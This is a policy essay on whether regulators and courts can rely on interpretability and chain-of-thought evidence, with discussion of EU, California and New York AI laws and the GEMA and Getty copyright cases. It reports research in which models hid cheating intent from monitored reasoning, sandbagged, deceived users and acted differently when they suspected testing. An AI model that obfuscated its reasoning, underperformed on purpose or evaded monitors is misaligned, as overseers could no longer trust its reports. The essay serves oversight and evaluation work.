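Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, so someone who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

Training can make this worse. In the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning showed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model still cheated often but learned to hide its intentions, so someone reading its reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly solved. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning.

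Written reasoning may also become less useful even if developers never penalise it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn that models could drift away from readable language if developers reward only their final results, and that some new designs might reason without writing anything down. A regulator that found written reasoning reliable for one model would have to check again for each new model.

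### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score) turns the score into a probability. Suppose a model had only two activations, 2 and 1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −1. The score would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which gives a 73% probability of dishonesty.

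Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested probes on the open model Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). When they set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still considered the probes too weak to be a robust defence against deception.

Those figures sound excellent, but they would produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 responses is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of those and flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 responses:

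| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 |

Only about 9% of the flagged responses would be deceptive. An investigator could use the flags to decide which conversations to read, but a flag alone would be poor evidence that the model had lied.

The probe might also have learned to recognise the instruction to lie, or a fictional setting, instead of dishonesty, because researchers often get their examples by telling a model to lie. It would then miss a model that lied without being told to.

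### Features, circuits and interventions

A single activation usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so it means little by itself. Researchers can train a second network to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few "features":

activations ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Researchers give each feature a name, such as "Texas", based on the text that activates it most strongly. A circuit is a set of features, with the connections between them, that leads to a particular output.

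*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces several circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to "Austin". When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model clearly described the school method of carrying the one, but this explanation did not match what it had computed.

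Such a circuit is a post hoc explanation, like SHAP or a heat map, and may not match how the model works. The sum of features only approximates the model's activations, and the researchers traced circuits through a simplified replacement model. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Researchers can check whether features affect an answer by intervening on them. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence that the features mattered than the fact that they were active. The test resembles changing an applicant's postcode to see whether a credit model's answer changes, except that the researcher edits the model's internal state instead of its input.

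Interventions can also give misleading results. A large enough change to a model's activations will disrupt almost anything it does, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. A model might also have a second way to reach the same answer, so suppressing one feature would not change the answer even if the model normally used that feature.

### Examples from system cards

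Developers publish much of this evidence in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a large test of written reasoning, in which an automated monitor checked conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use for deception, such as claiming to have used a tool when the model had not. The monitor flagged 4.8% of responses from an older model, o3, and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version.

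OpenAI also compared the monitor with the consensus of five human raters. The monitor found 84% of the responses that the raters considered deceptive, and 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive according to the raters. If those rates also hold for ordinary conversations, they can be used to correct the results:

| Per 10,000 responses | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 210 |
| Correctly flagged (81%) | 389 | 170 |
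| Deceptive but missed | 74 | 32 |
| **Estimated total deceptive** | **463** | **202** |

The corrected rates are 4.6% and 2.0%, so false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, and GPT-5 still does much better. But OpenAI checked the monitor on a sample balanced across kinds of deception, and its error rates may differ in ordinary use. The monitor and the raters would probably also miss deception that left no sign in the text. The figures therefore measure only visible deception, and a model that had just learned to write more carefully would score better.

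Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an intervention on the model's internals. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model had written that it might be in a test. Researchers identified internal patterns associated with this suspicion, suppressed them and reran some of the safety tests. The model misbehaved more often in some of the reruns.

A regulator would find this result useful because it suggests that the ordinary test results were partly too favourable, which would be hard to learn by reading more answers. However, suppressing the patterns might also have weakened something else, such as general caution. Anthropic chose the patterns, ran the experiment and reported the result, and no outsider could repeat the experiment without access to the model's internals.

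### What the frontier AI laws require

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Providers can show they meet these duties by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They can also choose another method, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The *Overview* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers.

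The chapter's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and studies of "model organisms", which are models that researchers have given a known flaw. The examples do not include probes, features or circuits, and the word "interpretability" does not appear in the chapter.

Even so, providers may need such methods in practice. Under the European Commission's code, evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including its activations "as appropriate". Providers must also use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming. If probes became the best way to detect this, a provider that didn't use them would have trouble claiming that its techniques were state of the art. The code also treats a lack of appropriate explainability as a possible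 source of systemic risk.

The code is much more explicit about written reasoning:

- Independent evaluators who monitor a model after its release should be able to read its chains of thought, if it has them.
- A provider can support the validity of an evaluation with reasoning traces that are legible and representative of the model's "inner workings".
- The provider's report to the EU's AI Office should cover changes that affect whether safety measures work, such as a chain of thought that people find harder to read.
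- Suggested safety measures include removing training data that might make written reasoning unfaithful.

The drafters evidently knew that a model's written reasoning can be false, since they made providers responsible for protecting its faithfulness, but they did not say how to measure faithfulness. If training taught a released model to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning, the provider would have good reason to report this, because the provider's monitoring would have become less effective.

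The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It does not have to include activations or probe scores, so AI Office officials could review a model's behaviour without seeing any of its internal data.

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, for each new model, summaries of their risk assessments.

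The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* similarly requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle such risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

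| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, features and circuits | Not named, but evaluators may need access to activations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Written reasoning | Named several times | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Can the developer choose its methods? | Yes, if they are state of the art | Yes | Yes |

Interpretability evidence could still matter under both state laws. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The deadline is 15 days after discovery in California, and in New York it is 72 hours after the developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

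If a probe flags a model as deceptive while the model is working on the company's own code, that flag alone probably would not support a reasonable belief, because most such flags could be false alarms. It might if the model had also written reasoning about avoiding a monitor. Neither law specifies what evidence is enough. A developer that never examines its models' internals may have fewer incidents to report, which is an unfortunate incentive not to examine them.

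The laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A company could be taking a legal risk if it announced that its probes had proved a model honest but left out how often the probes fail. In New York, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

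Other authorities have avoided the subject. American bank supervisors, for instance, left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance on models altogether.

### Government testing

No regulator appears to have based a published decision on a probe, a feature or a circuit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has done some of the most relevant testing, but it cannot block a model's release.

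In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers from the institute and their collaborators tested ways to catch models that deliberately underperform. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions. Another team studied the models' behaviour, examined their internals and trained them further, but could not reliably tell which ones were hiding abilities. Methods based on internals looked more promising at first than those based on behaviour, but they were also unreliable. Further training was the most effective way to bring out hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement was weak evidence that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

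Researchers from the institute also contributed to the paper by Korbak and colleagues, which recommends monitoring written reasoning alongside existing safety methods. They therefore see some value in this evidence, but warn that it may not last. No authority has to follow the paper's advice.

### Song lyrics inside a model

Copyright cases have required courts to decide what a generative model contains. In *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025), Munich's regional court (LG München I) ruled on a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and composers. GEMA argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics of nine German songs.

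The judges reached their conclusion in four steps:

1. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics.
2. GEMA had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and it had produced recognisable versions.
3. The lyrics were too long and complex for this to be chance.
4. The models therefore contained the lyrics in a form they could reproduce, which counts as a copy under German law.

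OpenAI replied that users can provoke almost any output. To show this, it wrote a puzzle of thirteen short questions whose combined answers made lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the example helped GEMA, because GEMA's questions had been very different.

OpenAI also argued that a copy had to be a distinct set of data that someone could locate in the model. The judges disagreed, comparing the model to a type of JPEG file in which the information about a picture is scattered. They did not decide how memorisation works in detail. GEMA therefore won a case about a model's contents without evidence from its activations or parameters.

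For cases in which nobody knows the training data, LG München I mentioned another method, which measures how certain a model is of each word. One such measure is perplexity:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (typical probability the model gave each word)

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to each word in a text. A model that gave every word of a lyric a 99% probability would have a perplexity of about 1.01, while one that gave each word 10% would have a perplexity of 10. A very low perplexity for a long and unusual text suggests memorisation. Perplexity is closer to internal evidence than the model's answers are, but it uses only the probabilities at the model's final step.

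The judgment was not yet binding when HÄRTING's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* reported that OpenAI had announced an appeal. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the court stretched "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope. That objection is mainly to the fourth step, and an appeal court could accept it and still agree that the outputs proved memorisation.

### A refused request for an expert

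The same court, LG München I, went further in its *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), in a case GEMA brought against the music generator Suno. GEMA's staff entered the original lyrics, title and style of six songs into Suno, which produced music that the judges found recognisable.

Suno asked the court to appoint an expert to determine whether the songs were stored in its model. The judges refused, holding that whether parameters can amount to a copy is a legal question and that Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs. Suno also argued that its model was too small to store its training data. The judges considered this irrelevant because GEMA had claimed only that the model contained six songs.

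Suno had a better point about selection. GEMA had entered the same prompt 176 times for the song "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and Suno makes two recordings for each prompt, or 352 in total. GEMA said it chose the output that showed the infringement most strikingly. The judges answered that repeating a prompt does not steer the model towards a result. This is true, but repetition makes a coincidental match more likely. If each unrelated recording had a 1% chance of resembling the song, the chance of at least one match in 352 would be about 97%.

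The selection matters little for a close copy but could matter a lot for a loose resemblance. If each recording had a one-in-a-million chance of matching, which seems more realistic for a long and detailed match, the chance of finding at least one match among 352 would be only about 0.04%. A court could deal with the selection by asking for all the outputs, without examining the model's internals.

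### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the GEMA judgment, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). During the trial, Getty, which licenses photographs, had dropped its claims about training and copied outputs. The main remaining copyright issue was whether the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the United Kingdom.

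Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs and never had. Getty had argued only that training had involved copying and that this was enough. The judge therefore relied on a mostly agreed account of how such models learn, and nobody had to search the model's parameters for a particular photograph.

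Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some generated images carried versions of its watermarks. As in Munich, the proof came from the model's outputs. In December 2025, Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

The London and Munich judgments conflict less on the facts than their results suggest. GEMA showed that a text model could reproduce particular lyrics, while Getty did not try to show that an image model had stored particular photographs. Neither court decided whether generative models in general contain their training data.

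Outputs were enough for GEMA because it needed to prove that the model contained the lyrics. Proving absence from outputs is much harder, since a model that never recites a lyric might still contain it, for example if a filter blocks the answer. Safety officials have this harder problem because they want to know that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive, which no number of honest answers can fully establish.

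### Applying the earlier tests

Interventions have the highest fidelity because they show whether an internal pattern affects behaviour. Probes and features show only that a pattern is present, and written reasoning can omit it. Developers could strengthen weak evidence by combining methods, for example by using a probe to find a suspicious pattern and then suppressing the pattern to see what changes.

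None of these methods has a known error rate for real deception by frontier models. Laboratories could test DNA software on samples whose contributors they knew, and the closest equivalent here is testing a method on a model with a planted flaw. The sandbagging experiment did this, with discouraging results. Better results would still leave some doubt, because a flaw that arises naturally in training may look different from a planted one.

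Independent checks of interpretability evidence are possible but uncommon. An outsider needs the model's activations, which developers guard closely because access to a model's internals could help someone steal it, but the EU code provides for evaluators to see them. In American courts, the redraft of proposed Rule 707 would encourage judges to ask whether the other side could examine the system. The same problem of access arose with the source code of the prosecution's DNA software.

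The usefulness of interpretability evidence depends on the decision it informs. An official reviewing a model's safety tests could act on the Claude Sonnet 4.5 result, perhaps by asking for a larger safety margin. A list of several hundred active features would help her much less. A songwriter who can show that a chatbot recites their song needs neither kind of evidence.

### Whether authorities should accept it early

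The best reason to accept interpretability evidence early is that the main alternative, behavioural testing, is becoming less reliable. If models increasingly recognise tests, good behaviour in tests will prove less, and authorities that wait for perfect interpretability may be left with evidence they cannot trust. Early acceptance could also improve interpretability methods. Ashley Deeks made this argument about courts and explainable AI, and it seems at least as strong here, since developers would have more reason to measure error rates if they expected officials to ask for them.

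However, an impressive internal analysis could reassure officials without justification, much as heat maps raise clinicians' confidence whether or not the software is right. Accepting such evidence could also make it less reliable. If regulators approved models whose reasoning looked honest or whose probes detected no deception, developers would be tempted to train for those results. The experiment by Baker and colleagues shows that this kind of training can teach a model to hide its intent to cheat from its written reasoning. A probe could fail in a similar way if the model learned to represent deception differently.

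These objections are much stronger against using the evidence to clear a model than against using it to raise an alarm. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to deceive, and an internal audit wrongly flags 10% of honest models. If the audit catches 90% of deceptive models, a clean result lowers her estimate to about 1%. If it catches only 20%, a clean result lowers her estimate only to about 9%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth for a frontier model, so she cannot tell how much a clean result should lower her estimate.

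An alarm is easier to handle because investigators can follow it up by reading the conversations, rerunning the task and suppressing the suspicious pattern. If the behaviour is real, they may be able to confirm it with evidence that does not depend on the probe. Authorities could reasonably start accepting interpretability evidence as a reason to investigate now. Developers that submit it should also report how often the method found planted flaws and whether they had trained the model against the method. Without both facts, an official could easily mistake a model that has learned to hide bad behaviour for one that behaves well.
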